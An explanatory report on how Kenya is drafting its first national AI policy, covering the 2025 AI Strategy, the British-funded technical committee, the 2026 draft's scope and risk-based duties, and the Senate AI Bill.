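# Kenya's first national AI policy: the drafting committee, the 2026 draft and the stalled AI Bill

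## Kenya's AI rules before the committee

In January 2026 Kenya launched a technical committee to write its first national policy on artificial intelligence (AI) and other emerging technologies. The Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy (the ICT ministry) leads the work, and the British High Commission funds it. The ministry's main partner is the Kenya ICT Action Network (KICTANet), which brings together many kinds of organisations to work on technology policy. The committee's draft went out for public comment on 21 July 2026.

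Kenya already had a national AI strategy, which the ICT ministry launched in March 2025, and several general laws that apply to AI systems. The Senate has also had an AI Bill before it since 2026. The later argument over the draft policy is largely about the order in which these documents should come. They are easy to confuse, partly because officials and newspapers have called the same text both a "strategy" and a "policy".

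### Strategy, policy, bill and regulations

Under Article 94 of Kenya's 2010 constitution, only Parliament can make law unless the constitution or an Act gives someone else that power. A ministry therefore cannot create legal duties for a company merely by publishing a plan.

| Document | Who adopts it | Legal force | Kenya's AI example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strategy | Usually the responsible ministry | None; it sets goals and projects | Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030 |
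| Policy | The Cabinet, on a ministry's proposal | None over the public; it commits the government to a course | Draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies Policy, 2026 |
| Bill | Parliament passes it and the President assents, which makes it an Act | None as a bill, binding as an Act | Artificial Intelligence Bill, Senate Bill No. 4 of 2026 |
| Regulations | A minister or agency, using a power in an Act | Binding, within the limits of that Act | None so far |

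A strategy is mostly a list of things to build or fund, with progress indicators. A policy states what the government wants, which bodies will be responsible and which laws it means to change. The Cabinet adopted a national outsourcing policy in mid-2026, as Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenya's Cabinet forms AI committee, adopts outsourcing policy*, and the AI policy would normally take the same route. Ministries sometimes also lay a policy before Parliament as a sessional paper, which gives it more political weight but still does not make it law.

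Press accounts can blur the difference between policy and law. In *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans' data*, Ogada (2026) wrote that the draft policy "requires" AI systems to be transparent, secure and accountable, but nobody could take a company to court for breaching that part of the policy. Ogada also reported that the policy is to guide an AI Governance Act and regulations, which would give the safeguards legal backing. In *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT), a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, also distinguished policy from law. It singled out the AI Bill, among the AI documents now in preparation, as the attempt to put AI governance into binding legislation.

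The law governs how officials make a policy, even though the policy itself is not law. Article 10 of the constitution lists public participation among the values that bind public officers when they make policy decisions. The ICT ministry cited this duty in its *Call for Comments on the Draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies Policy* (2026). If a ministry skipped public participation, opponents could challenge the policy in court on that ground.

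### The Strategy of March 2025

William Kabogo, the Cabinet Secretary (minister) for ICT, launched the ministry's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* in Nairobi on 27 March 2025. Its stated aim is to make Kenya a regional leader in AI research, innovation and commercial use. The European Union and Germany paid for its production, and the ministry also thanked Canadian and British agencies for supporting it. Foreign money therefore helped pay for Kenya's AI planning well before the British-funded committee was set up.

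The ministry built the Strategy on three pillars:

- **Digital infrastructure.** This covers broadband, computing power, energy and hardware. The projects include three data centres able to run AI workloads and a national factory for AI chips, both within five years.
- **Data.** The ministry wants a national data policy, common standards so that public bodies can exchange records, stronger rules on keeping data in the country, and local "data labs" where researchers can obtain clean datasets for training models.
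- **Research and innovation.** Here the plans are for regional research centres, support for start-ups (including free cloud credits and development tools for 500 of them) and a change to procurement rules so that government buys Kenyan AI products first.

Four enablers support the pillars. *Governance* means the policies, laws and safety standards around AI. *Talent development* ranges from AI lessons in schools to easier work visas for foreign specialists. *Investment* includes a public innovation fund and training for at least 1,000 potential investors. Under *ethics, equity and inclusion*, the ministry planned a compulsory ethical impact assessment for AI in the public sector and a channel for citizens' complaints, possibly through the Ombudsman.

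Some of these goals, especially a domestic chip factory within five years, look hard to achieve given the state of Kenya's infrastructure. The Strategy reproduces a 2023 index from the consultancy Oxford Insights that ranked the country's infrastructure 101st in the world, and it lists unreliable electricity, water and networks among the obstacles.

The most often cited cost of the Strategy is 152 billion Kenyan shillings (Sh152 billion). Kimani (2025), in *Kenya launches National AI strategy with Ksh.152B implementation budget*, reports that the government needs at least that much by 2030 and that digital infrastructure would take half. *Kenya unveils Ksh 152B AI development plan*, by Owili and Aoko for the state broadcaster, attributes the figure to Kabogo. The published Strategy doesn't include the figure or any overall budget, so it has no breakdown to check the figure against.

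It is also unclear who will pay. The Standard, in *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*, converted the sum to about $1.18 billion and reported that the government had yet to fully resolve the financing. Kihaki, in *AI budget gap raises election preparedness fears*, has since reported that the government has no dedicated budget allocation for AI. Other budget lines may still include money for AI projects, but on that evidence Sh152 billion is an estimate of need rather than a commitment to spend.

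The ministry set indicators for every objective, such as the number of local data centres that meet an industry standard or the number of AI start-ups in operation. In April 2026 Kenya's contact point supplied an entry on the Strategy, *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (2026), to a policy database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). According to the entry, the Strategy had not yet been evaluated, but an evaluation was planned.

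### Policy first, an Act later

The governance chapter matters most for what came afterwards. In it the ICT ministry set out how Kenya should arrive at rules for AI. Its main steps, in the order of the document, are these:

1. **Write a policy.** The government develops a national policy on AI and emerging technologies that aligns with the Strategy.
2. **Use soft regulation.** Officials "proactively" put in place a soft framework, which in practice means guidelines, codes of practice and standards that carry no legal penalty.
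3. **Pass an Act.** "As AI matures in Kenya", the government develops an AI and Other Emerging Technologies Act, with regulations under it.
4. **Test rules in sandboxes.** A regulatory sandbox lets a firm try out a product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed, so that the regulator learns what a sensible rule would look like.

CIPIT identified the same four steps in the same order. The ministry added supporting work to these steps: local safety standards enforced by audits, a national institute for AI risk and safety, and a review of existing laws on employment, intellectual property and computer crime.

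The steps are numbered, but their order is loose and none has a date. The ministry gave no test for when AI has "matured", and the only indicator for this part of the plan is a count of laws reviewed and enacted, so people could reasonably disagree about whether it is time for an Act. The sandboxes are listed last, but their stated purpose is to inform the regulatory framework, so at least some would have to run before Parliament settles the Act.

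The caution may reflect what the ministry heard while drafting. In its online survey, which drew responses from 17 of Kenya's 47 counties, some respondents wanted AI to develop before the state imposed rules, while others wanted clear policies and laws from the outset. Focus group participants warned that overregulation could stifle small and medium-sized firms in particular. Starting with a policy and soft rules and leaving an Act for later partly satisfies both sides.

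Kabogo himself departed from this order on the day of the launch. He promised to send Parliament an AI Bill within four months, Kimani reported, which would have meant by late July 2025. Work on the policy that was supposed to come first began only in November 2025, according to *Kenya Begins Drafting National AI and Emerging Technologies Policy* (Chepkorir, 2026). The AI Bill now in the Senate came from a senator, Karen Nyamu.

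### Laws that already reach AI

Kenya has no AI statute in force, but a company that builds or uses AI there does not operate in a legal vacuum. Four bodies of law matter most:

- **Data Protection Act, 2019.** It governs how organisations collect, use and store personal data, and it includes a right concerning decisions that a machine makes alone. AI systems that learn from or act on information about people fall under it.
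- **Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act, 2018.** It creates offences such as unauthorised access to computer systems and places duties on those who own or operate critical information infrastructure. An AI system that forms part of such infrastructure brings those duties with it.
- **Kenya Information and Communications Act, 1998.** It set up the regulator that is now the Communications Authority of Kenya and provides for the licensing of telecommunications and broadcasting. It touches AI indirectly, through the networks and services on which AI products run.
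- **Consumer law, chiefly the Consumer Protection Act, 2012.** It protects buyers against false, misleading or unconscionable claims by sellers, and that protection extends to people who buy or use AI products.

The accounting firm EY (2026) wrote in an alert on the AI Bill that general legislation, above all the Data Protection Act, had largely shaped AI governance in Kenya up to the middle of 2026. The Communications Authority has gained some experience with sandboxes, one of the Strategy's tools. It works with technology developers through one, according to *Emerging Digital Technologies for Kenya*, another entry in the OECD's database.

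In the Strategy, the ICT ministry listed these "robust existing legal frameworks" among Kenya's strengths because they offer some redress when AI causes harm. Among the country's limitations, it judged the same laws insufficient for the complexities of AI and said that regulators work separately, without a unified approach. Both assessments can be true, because each statute covers AI only as a user of personal data, as part of a critical system or as a product for sale, and no agency is responsible for examining AI systems as such. The law firm CMS says more bluntly in *AI laws and regulation in Kenya* that the country currently has no regulatory oversight of AI.

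For example, if a model that advises farmers on crop disease handles no personal data and is not part of a critical system, data protection and cybercrime law do little to regulate the quality of its advice. A farmer who paid for the advice might have a claim under consumer law, but only after the crop had failed.

Two earlier attempts to fill the gap had stalled. The Kenya Bureau of Standards released a draft code of practice for AI in April 2024, and the Robotics Society of Kenya, a private association, prepared a Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill in 2023. According to CMS, the code is still not final and the bill has made no legislative progress. The ministry said the bill failed because government, regulators, civil society and business had not given it meaningful support.

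The draft policy would keep the general laws and amend them. In *Kenya's AI governance framework continues to take shape*, Issaias and Khaoma, lawyers at the firm Bowmans in Kenya, read it as a roadmap for reforming existing laws. If they are right, the statutes listed above will still apply to AI whether or not a separate AI Act passes.

### Which document is the "first" policy?

Ogada described the July 2026 draft as Kenya's first national policy on AI. An earlier headline, *Government to unveil AI draft policy in two months, says PS Tanui* (Vidija, 2025), had used "policy" for what appears to have been the Strategy. The article, published on 3 March 2025, refers to "the 2025-2030 draft strategy", and the Strategy came out 24 days later. The article does not quote John Tanui, the ICT ministry's principal secretary, using the word "policy", so the label may have been the newspaper's.

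Some publications still called the Strategy a policy. In an article published after November 2025, The Standard called Kenya the 16th African country to adopt a national AI "policy". CIPIT's *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030* gave Kenya the same rank for having a national AI "strategy". EY's *Kenya releases the National AI Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) summarised the Strategy's aims under the heading "National AI policy value proposition".

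The distinction between an AI policy and an AI strategy is also unclear elsewhere in Africa. The ICT ministry's survey of the continent's AI strategies included Rwanda's, which is officially titled the National Artificial Intelligence Policy. The ministry also called national strategies "powerful and peculiar hybrid policies", a fair description, since they mix statements of principle with lists of projects.

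The ministry did not treat the Strategy as Kenya's AI policy. It wrote in the document that "there is no specific policy on AI" and made writing one the first item in its governance plan. The Strategy is Kenya's first national AI strategy, as Inside Privacy described it in *Kenya's AI Strategy 2025–2030*. The 2026 draft is the first document the government has prepared as a national AI policy, and it will become the country's first AI policy in the full sense only if the Cabinet adopts it.

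Whether the Strategy counts as the policy matters because, if it does, the first step of the sequence has been complete since March 2025 and Parliament is free to proceed with an Act. According to the ministry, that step was still incomplete when the committee began work.

Officials have also differed on whether the policy or the Strategy ranks higher. The Strategy calls for a policy that aligns with it. Mary Kerema, the government's secretary for ICT, e-government and the digital economy, described the coming policy as the overarching framework "from which strategies can be developed". The policy is also broader, because the Strategy concentrates on AI and mostly leaves out technologies such as blockchain and connected devices. Chepkorir reported that the policy is meant to complement the Strategy. Since the Strategy runs until 2030, officials may have to decide which document takes precedence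 where the two differ.

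## The technical committee, its sponsors and its timetable

The ICT ministry began work on the policy with a workshop at a Nairobi hotel on 18 November 2025, nearly eight months after it launched the Strategy. According to TechAfrica News' *Kenya Launches Inception Workshop to Develop National AI and Emerging Technologies Policy* (2025), the ministry's partners for the event were KICTANet and UK International Development, the name the British government uses for its aid work. Britain was therefore involved before the committee was formed.

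Emmanuel Kata, the ministry's secretary for ICT and cybersecurity, gave the keynote on behalf of the principal secretary. After a panel on the opportunities and risks of AI for development, the participants broke into groups on ethics, data governance, innovation and regulation. The organisers wanted the groups' suggestions to shape the policy's core chapters, so participants were already discussing part of the outline about two months before the committee's launch.

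The technical committee followed in January 2026. iAfrica, a news site covering African technology, reported that the committee's work was to include a framework for responsible use of AI in sectors such as agriculture and health. The committee was to write several drafts, with members contributing expertise in ethics, data governance, infrastructure and AI safety.

Information about this mandate comes mainly from press reports. Kenyan ministers often set up task forces through a notice in the Kenya Gazette, the government's official journal, which names the members and lists their terms of reference. Reports of the January launch mention no such notice or published terms of reference, so it is unclear how the committee settles disagreements or whether the ministry can rewrite its text before sending it to the Cabinet.

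### Who sits on the committee

iAfrica listed experts from academia, civil society, government, startups and "international partners". Chepkorir gave the same list without the international partners. If iAfrica's version is right, foreign organisations have seats on the drafting body as well as paying for it, but neither outlet said which organisations these might be.

Startups are the only businesses on either list. The organisers planned to hear from the wider private sector and the media at roundtables, where they could comment but not help with the drafting. Trade unions and county governments are also missing from both lists, although some members may have links to them.

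The coverage does name several people who took part in the process:

| Person | Position | Known part in the process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mary Kerema | Government secretary for ICT, e-government and the digital economy | Described the policy's purpose at the January launch |
| Emmanuel Kata | Ministry secretary for ICT and cybersecurity | Gave the keynote at the November workshop |
| Bernard Rotich | Acting secretary for digital governance and data governance | Attended the workshop |
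| John Kiria | Director for partnerships, research and emerging technologies | Spoke at a roundtable in March 2026 |
| Grace Githaiga | Chief executive and convenor of KICTANet | Spoke at the launch about public participation |
| Ali Hussein | Chairman of KICTANet | Attended the workshop |
| Wilfred Omondi | Emerging technology adviser at the British High Commission | Explained the British role at the launch |
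| Charles Juma | Country lead for the UK Digital Access Programme | Attended the workshop |

Some of them may be members, but the reports don't identify any of them as members or name a chair. The committee has at least a post for a chair, because in July 2026 the ICT ministry asked the public to address comments to an unnamed "ChairPerson, Committee on AI and Other Emerging Technologies". Without a list of members, nobody outside the process can check how many seats each sector has or whether officials outnumber everyone else.

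The committee is also easy to confuse with other bodies. Chepkorir called it a "Technical Working Group", also the name of the group that prepared the Strategy. That earlier group had experts from a similar range of sectors and included Richard Odongo of the law firm Bowmans, according to Press Portal's *Kenya Launches National Strategy For Responsible AI Development* (2025). The Cabinet committee of 30 June 2026 is another separate body.

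On 4 December 2026, Whitehead (2026) reported a proposal from a "government technical committee" in *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats and Deepfakes*. This was probably not the policy committee, which also includes academics, civil society and startups, but the description is too brief to be sure.

### Who leads, who runs the work and who pays

The ministry leads the process and treats the draft as its own. In the call for comments, it wrote that it had developed the text "through a multi-stakeholder committee". It also had the committee's post sent care of the principal secretary at the ministry's offices. The committee can recommend a final text, but the ministry would take the policy to the Cabinet.

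KICTANet is the "lead implementing partner", which in aid projects usually means the organisation that runs a project from day to day. Here that would include organising meetings and supporting the drafters. The term does not mean that KICTANet would carry out the policy once the Cabinet had adopted it.

KICTANet has also questioned whether the AI Bill's promoters consulted enough people, and Capital FM's *Kenya moves to regulate AI but who will call the shots* quotes its view that "we should not rush to pass it in its current form". The criticism may be fair, but KICTANet has an interest in the outcome, because an Act passed first would settle some of the questions its own project is meant to answer.

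The British High Commission in Nairobi funds the policy process. Omondi said at the launch that the UK government's role was to provide this funding and to offer expertise where needed. iAfrica reported that the support comes through the High Commission's "governance and digital transformation portfolio" and is part of a wider partnership between the two countries on responsible AI.

The British aid programme behind that portfolio is less certain. The most likely candidate is the Digital Access Programme, which promotes affordable and safe internet use in Kenya and several other countries. Its country lead attended the inception workshop, but that is weak evidence, and neither TechAfrica News nor iAfrica identified the programme as the source of the money.

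The sum is also unknown. Coverage of the workshop, the launch and the later roundtables gives no figure, and it isn't clear what the money pays for. Britain might be funding venues and travel, KICTANet's staff, or consultants who write the text. Hiring the drafters could give it a good deal of control over the policy's wording, while paying for a conference room would give it little.

### The work plan and the delay

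The committee's work plan had five phases: scoping and stakeholder engagement, drafting, consultation, finalisation and implementation. iAfrica reported target dates for some steps, and the table compares them with what happened.

| Phase | Target | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoping and stakeholder engagement | Sectoral roundtables in February 2026 | Roundtables still under way in March |
| Drafting | Substantial drafts by March 2026 | Ministry opened a draft for comment on 21 July |
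| Consultation | No separate date reported | Written comments from 21 July to 4 August |
| Finalisation | June 2026 | No final text reported by early December |
| Implementation | No date reported | Not begun |

The plan started to slip in the spring. The business news site Khusoko covered a roundtable in March, when substantial drafts were due, and described the sessions as "pre-consolidation" briefings. The committee may have had working drafts by then, but the term suggests that it had not yet combined them into one text. The ministry was also still gathering views in other ways. It opened a national dialogue on AI on 9 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Kenya*, an entry in a database of digital regulation.

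The whole text should have been final by the end of June, but the public did not see a draft until three weeks later, almost four months after the end of March. In early December the policy was more than five months late.

Slow drafting explains only part of the delay. The plan allowed about three months between substantial drafts and a final policy. After the ministry opened the draft for comment, four and a half months passed without a final version. At that pace, the committee would have missed the June target even if it had finished its draft on time in March.

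The coverage contains no official explanation for the delay. The timetable looks short for a policy that covers AI and other technologies across the whole economy, particularly as the organisers wanted several drafts and broad participation. The ministry was also working on related documents. Speakers at the March roundtable said a data management policy, which would cover data sharing, was still in progress, while Kiria expected new guidelines on government use of cloud services to be approved within about a month. The committee may have needed to know the likely content of those documents before it could finalise its own policy, though nobody involved has given that as the reason.

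In the plan, "finalise" could also have meant either that the committee would finish its text or that the Cabinet would approve the policy. The five phases, as iAfrica reported them, had no separate step for Cabinet approval. The process missed the June target under either meaning.

### Had the government adopted the policy by December 2026?

The government had almost certainly not finalised the policy by 21 August, when Capital FM still described it as a draft after comments had closed. Ogada wrote in July that the government had "unveiled" the policy, but that text was the consultation draft.

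The latest evidence that the Cabinet had not adopted a national policy comes from Whitehead (2026). *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* reported on 4 December that a committee of senators wanted AI legislation to wait for such a policy. The senators would have had little reason to say so if the Cabinet had already adopted one. They may have settled their recommendation some time before the report appeared, so the Cabinet could have approved a policy in between, but there is no sign that it did.

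At least two steps remain. The committee has to revise the draft in light of the comments, and the ministry then has to take the result to the Cabinet. The government said it would incorporate the feedback into the final policy before implementation, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Kenya opens draft AI policy for public consultation*. In its own notice, the ministry wrote only that the comments "will inform its review" and gave no new date for a final text.

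### The agreement with MindHYVE.ai and DV8 Infosystems

In June 2025, five months before the inception workshop, KICTANet made a different arrangement for writing an AI policy, signing a memorandum of understanding in Nairobi with two technology companies, MindHYVE.ai and DV8 Infosystems. Waweru (2025), in *Kenya Partners with US AI Firms to Co-Create National AI Policy*, described MindHYVE.ai as a California-based AI company and DV8 Infosystems as its official integration partner, which installs systems made up of several AI agents.

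Despite that headline, the Kenyan government was not one of the three parties. It was the intended recipient of their work. HapaKenya's *KICTANet, MindHYVE.ai & DV8 Infosystems to develop Kenya's AI policy* sets out what the parties agreed to do:

- contribute technical, ethical and regulatory elements to the design of the policy;
- build in ways for underrepresented groups to take part;
- deliver a "comprehensive, publication-ready policy framework" to the government.

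The agreement was vague about which document the parties would work on. Both outlets reported that the parties would co-develop a national AI policy and also refine the Strategy, which the ministry had published less than three months earlier. Waweru wrote that the partnership would guide the Strategy's "formation". He also wrote that a proposed Joint Policy Task Team would steer the process, while HapaKenya reported only that the parties "may" form one.

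Bill Faruki, the founder and chief executive of MindHYVE.ai, called the work "a national protocol for intelligence itself". Githaiga called the agreement a pivotal moment for responsible AI in Kenya. Neither outlet reported a deadline or any payment.

Little seems to have come of the agreement. Neither company appears in TechAfrica News's account of the November workshop, in iAfrica's or Chepkorir's coverage of the committee's launch, or in Khusoko's March 2026 list of partners. There is no report that the task team ever met or that the government received a framework. By November the ministry was leading a new process with British support, and the simplest explanation is that this process replaced the agreement.

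The companies could still have had some influence. KICTANet was a party to the agreement and now runs the drafting project, so it could have passed on ideas or text from the earlier work. The committee's unnamed members from startups or international partners could also include someone from either company. There is no evidence for either possibility, but a published list of members would show whether anyone from the companies is on the committee.

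### Have the sponsors shaped the text?

A company that sells AI systems has an interest in how they are regulated. A foreign government may have one too, if it wants another country's rules to suit its own firms or resemble its own approach. Foreign donors also paid for the Strategy, but a policy commits the government more firmly than a strategy does.

Omondi presented the British role as modest, saying at the launch that the policy "cannot be delivered by one person" and calling it a collective effort for the Kenyan public. Britain could still influence the policy, because expertise affects content in a way that money for meetings may not. Khusoko described the support as a sign of Britain's commitment to ethical, inclusive and transparent AI governance across Africa, so the High Commission presumably cares what the policy contains.

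One remark from the March roundtable lends some support to the worry. Khusoko quoted a speaker, apparently an official, who wanted to ensure that the output "is relevant to the investor, is relevant to the donor". This could suggest drafting to please funders, but the speaker also included "anybody", even a startup, and so may have meant that the policy should be useful to everyone. Other speakers wanted clear and protective rules for investors because Africa had attracted only about 0.1% of the previous year's global investment in AI. Kenyans who want more investment have reason to favour rules that companies like, even if no foreign sponsor asks for them.

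The draft itself is a better test, and several of its main features run against the interests of foreign technology companies. Khusoko's summary of the July text reported that the drafters treated growing reliance on foreign-controlled systems as a gap the policy must close. They made "sovereignty and strategic autonomy" one of nine themes and extended the policy to foreign companies whose AI systems people use in Kenya. Sovereignty was not among the four group topics at the workshop that Britain co-organised, so the drafters evidently felt free to go beyond that agenda.

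The proposed Kenya AI Safety Institute is perhaps the most British-looking part of the draft, since it resembles a body that Britain set up in 2023. But the ministry had already planned a national institute for AI risk and safety in the Strategy, before the committee existed. That weakens the case for British influence through the committee. It doesn't rule out earlier influence, because British agencies had also supported the Strategy.

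The draft would also give operators of legacy systems, meaning AI systems already in use when the policy takes effect, two years to assess the systems' risks, or three if they are high-risk. Companies would welcome this concession. It would benefit foreign providers, but also Kenyan banks, hospitals and government departments, any of which could have asked for it.

The evidence therefore suggests that the draft was not written for foreign companies, but it is too thin to show how much the British advisers contributed. The committee's successive drafts would be much more informative, especially with a record of who proposed each change. Disclosure in the ministry's call for comments would also have helped. The call mentioned neither the British funding nor KICTANet, so people who had missed the earlier press coverage could not have learned from it who was paying for the policy.

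## What the draft policy covers and what it would require

The Ministry of Information, Communications, and the Digital Economy put the draft on its website when it opened the consultation. Its *Call for Comments* (2026) describes the draft as a coherent national framework for developing, deploying and using AI and other emerging technologies. Journalists and lawyers who have since summarised the text agree on the outline but differ on some details, including the definition of an emerging technology, whose exact wording would determine which companies have to comply.

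The draft's duties would not bind anyone until legislation followed. Section 3.5.1 commits the government to preparing an AI and Other Emerging Technologies Governance Act for that purpose, as Kambua reported in *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy* (2026).

### The nine themes

Khusoko lists nine themes: research and commercialisation; uses of AI in particular sectors; skills; environmental sustainability; governance and law; data; ethics, safety, security and inclusion; infrastructure; and sovereignty and strategic autonomy. Companies' duties seem to come mainly from the governance and ethics themes, with some rules on data and hosting under sovereignty.

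Much of the rest of the draft covers what the government would build or promote. Ogada names agriculture, healthcare, education, financial services and public administration as the priority sectors. For instance, the government wants AI tools to warn farmers of droughts and pests and to speed up the diagnosis of tuberculosis and cervical cancer. Techpoint Africa's *Kenya's draft AI policy is open for public feedback* also describes "National AI Missions" in areas such as climate resilience and rural healthcare, and a programme to build language and voice systems for Kiswahili and Kenya's indigenous languages.

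To make the economic case for the policy, the drafters cited estimates from the accounting firm PwC and the OECD that AI could add 14–16% to world output by 2030 and between $1.2 trillion and $1.5 trillion to Africa's economy, according to Khusoko. These global and continental estimates are a poor guide to how much Kenya would gain.

### What counts as an emerging technology

The policy would cover technologies other than AI if they met at least two of four criteria, Khusoko reports:

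- the technology evolves rapidly;
- it could combine with other technologies;
- existing law has gaps in dealing with it;
- it carries unresolved risks to ethics, safety or rights.

Blockchain, one of Khusoko's examples, qualifies because it meets two of the criteria, whether or not it is still evolving rapidly some 17 years after the launch of bitcoin. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep and that no single party can easily change. Developers already combine it with other technologies, such as payment apps and sensors that track goods, so it meets the second criterion. It also carries an unresolved risk to rights, because Kenya's Data Protection Act lets people ask for their data to be erased in some circumstances and entries on a blockchain are very hard to delete.

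Almost any software can combine with other software, so in practice a digital technology might need to meet only one of the other three criteria. Techpoint Africa gives an even looser definition, covering technologies that evolve rapidly, create new governance challenges *or* converge with AI, so a single feature could be enough. Khusoko's account is more specific and so probably closer to the text. Techpoint Africa's examples include connected household and industrial devices, autonomous systems and advanced communications.

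It is less clear what would happen once a technology qualified. Most of the reported duties concern AI systems, and some, such as checking a model for bias, would make little sense for a quantum computer. The government would probably have to write separate rules for each technology, but the broad definition would let it do so without amending the policy.

### Who would have to comply

A company could fall under the policy without having an office in Kenya. Issaias and Khaoma list several links to the country that would be enough, each illustrated here with an invented example.

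| Link with Kenya | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Someone in Kenya buys or deploys the system | A hospital in Mombasa buys diagnostic software from an American company |
| Someone in Kenya accesses or relies on the system | An accountant in Kisumu uses a chatbot that runs on servers in Asia |
| Someone uses the system's outputs in Kenya | A London consultancy produces crop forecasts with AI and sells them to a Kenyan exporter |
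| The system has "direct and foreseeable effects" in Kenya | A foreign employer uses AI to reject job applicants who live in Nairobi |

According to Techpoint Africa, the effects can be on individuals or public interests. A foreign system that disrupted Kenya's electricity supply could therefore be covered even if nobody could identify an individual victim.

The policy would also reach companies that supply only part of an AI system. Khusoko names cloud providers, model developers and data annotation firms that serve the Kenyan market. Annotation firms employ people to label the text, images or recordings that models learn from. Techpoint Africa adds technology vendors, suppliers to the public sector and AI assurance providers, which check other companies' systems.

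Naming these businesses makes it harder for a cloud company to argue that it only rents out computers and doesn't run any AI. But a cloud company often can't see what its customers' models do, so it could hardly have the same duties as the developer. The future Act would have to define the duties of each kind of company.

Khusoko reports that the policy would not apply to consumers who use AI tools for personal, non-commercial purposes, or to research that takes place in a controlled setting and does not affect the public.

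The personal-use exemption presumably applies to the user and not the provider. A student who asked a chatbot for help with an essay would have no duties under the policy. If the company behind the chatbot were exempt too, the makers of the most popular AI products would be exempt for much of their Kenyan business, which the drafters probably did not intend.

The research exemption would let a university team train a model on old chest X-rays inside its laboratory. The team would probably lose the exemption once it tried the model on patients. It is less clear whether the exemption would still apply if the team never ran a trial but published the model for anyone to download.

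Neither exemption would change other laws. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which explains how the existing Data Protection Act applies to AI, covers any organisation that develops systems trained on personal data. The university would have to follow that Act if anyone could link the X-rays to particular patients.

Foreign companies that already follow similar rules at home might avoid some duplication. Issaias and Khaoma report that Kenya could recognise compliance with "substantially equivalent" foreign rules after the Cabinet Secretary had assessed whether those rules were adequate. The criteria and procedure would be set later. As the lawyers describe it, the Cabinet Secretary would assess the foreign rules, not the individual company, so a careful developer from a country with no AI law might get no benefit. Because a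 minister would decide, trade and diplomacy could also influence the decision.

### Does the policy reach too far abroad?

Issaias and Khaoma point out that the draft has no clear threshold based on whether a company intended to offer its system in Kenya. If two developers in Brazil put a free transcription tool online and a Kenyan call centre started relying on it without telling them, the developers would, on the lawyers' account, fall under the policy even though they had never looked for a Kenyan customer. The phrase "direct and foreseeable" wouldn't help them, because it applies only to the system's effects, not to the other links with Kenya.

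Europe's General Data Protection Regulation has a narrower test. It applies to a company outside the European Union (EU) if the company offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. The fact that Europeans can open a website isn't enough to show that its owner is offering them goods or services.

One argument for a wider rule is that a deepfake tool could hurt people in Kenya even if its owners had never advertised there. Another is that a company could try to avoid being caught by a test of intention by never mentioning Kenya. The wider approach also has precedents. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner describes Kenya's Data Protection Act as protecting the data of people located in Kenya, whether or not an organisation set out to serve them. The EU's AI Act also covers some foreign providers because people use their systems' output in the EU.

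The lawyers are still right that the wording they describe is too open-ended. The problem is worst for small providers, who may not know that they have Kenyan users, while large AI companies can usually tell from payments and account details. Parliament could fix most of the problem by applying the law only to companies that deliberately offer their products to Kenyan customers or could foresee effects in Kenya, whatever other links they have to the country.

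Without some limit, the government would have legal authority over far more companies than it could supervise. Kambua noted that many Kenyan institutions that would have to govern AI are already short of resources. Some cautious providers might also block Kenyan users to avoid the risk, which would hurt the local businesses the policy is meant to help.

### How the risk tiers would work

The drafters chose a risk-based approach, which Techpoint Africa describes as sorting systems into tiers by their impact, with stricter duties for systems that could do more harm. High-risk systems would need impact assessments, independent audits, and stricter documentation, testing, monitoring, security and human oversight. Lower-risk systems would have "proportionate" obligations. An online shop that recommends shoes might only need to keep little more than basic records, while a system that helps decide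 who receives a welfare payment would probably have to meet all the high-risk requirements.

Neither Techpoint Africa nor Khusoko reported how many tiers there would be or where the boundaries would fall. Ogada gives some indication, listing loan approvals, recruitment, healthcare, insurance and government programmes as areas with stricter controls. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner has a similar list of high-risk applications under existing law, including credit scoring, employment, healthcare, criminal justice and children's services.

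The policy's top tier will probably overlap heavily with those lists. It may need to go further, because the commissioner's guidance deals with personal data and some dangerous systems use none. For example, a model that controls the gates of a dam could kill people.

It is unclear from the published accounts of the draft who would decide which tier a system belongs in, so this may be another matter for the regulations. Companies could classify their own systems quickly but would have a reason to choose the lower tier, while a public body would need a large staff to classify every system.

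### Duties over a system's life

Issaias and Khaoma expect the duties to go well beyond an initial risk rating and to apply from a system's design through its deployment and use. The table lists the main duties that they and Techpoint Africa describe, in a likely order.

| Stage | Duty | What it would probably involve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development | Documentation | Recording the training data, the design choices and the system's known limits |
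| Before launch | Impact assessment | Working out whom the system could harm, how badly, and how to reduce the harm |
| Before launch | Testing | Checking the system's accuracy, security and treatment of different groups |
| In use | Monitoring and human oversight | Watching for new errors and giving staff the power to step in |
| In use | Independent audit | Having an outsider check the system and the company's records |
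| After a failure | Incident reporting | Reporting and investigating failures, misuse, cyberattacks and safety events |

According to Ogada, the proposed Kenya AI Safety Institute would also assess high-risk systems for bias, security and compliance with ethical standards before they were "widely deployed". "Widely" suggests that a company could run a pilot before the assessment. The regulations would need to define the word, or a lender could call a trial with 50,000 borrowers a pilot.

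Incident reporting has a similar gap. Issaias and Khaoma don't mention a deadline for reports or how serious an incident must be to require one. Without a minimum, cautious companies might report every wrong chatbot answer while others reported almost nothing, and officials would struggle to learn much from the reports.

The Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa (CIPESA), a civil society group, asked the drafting committee to make human rights and gender impact assessments mandatory for high-risk systems, Kambua reported. Techpoint Africa had already described impact assessments for such systems as mandatory, so the most likely explanation for the request is that the draft requires an assessment but doesn't specify that it must examine rights and gender. If so, a company could assess only technical failures and security.

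CIPESA also wants the checks to come before deployment. It cited Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises in Kenya. When the High Court ruled on the project in 2025, Worldcoin had already collected the scans, which limits what a court can do.

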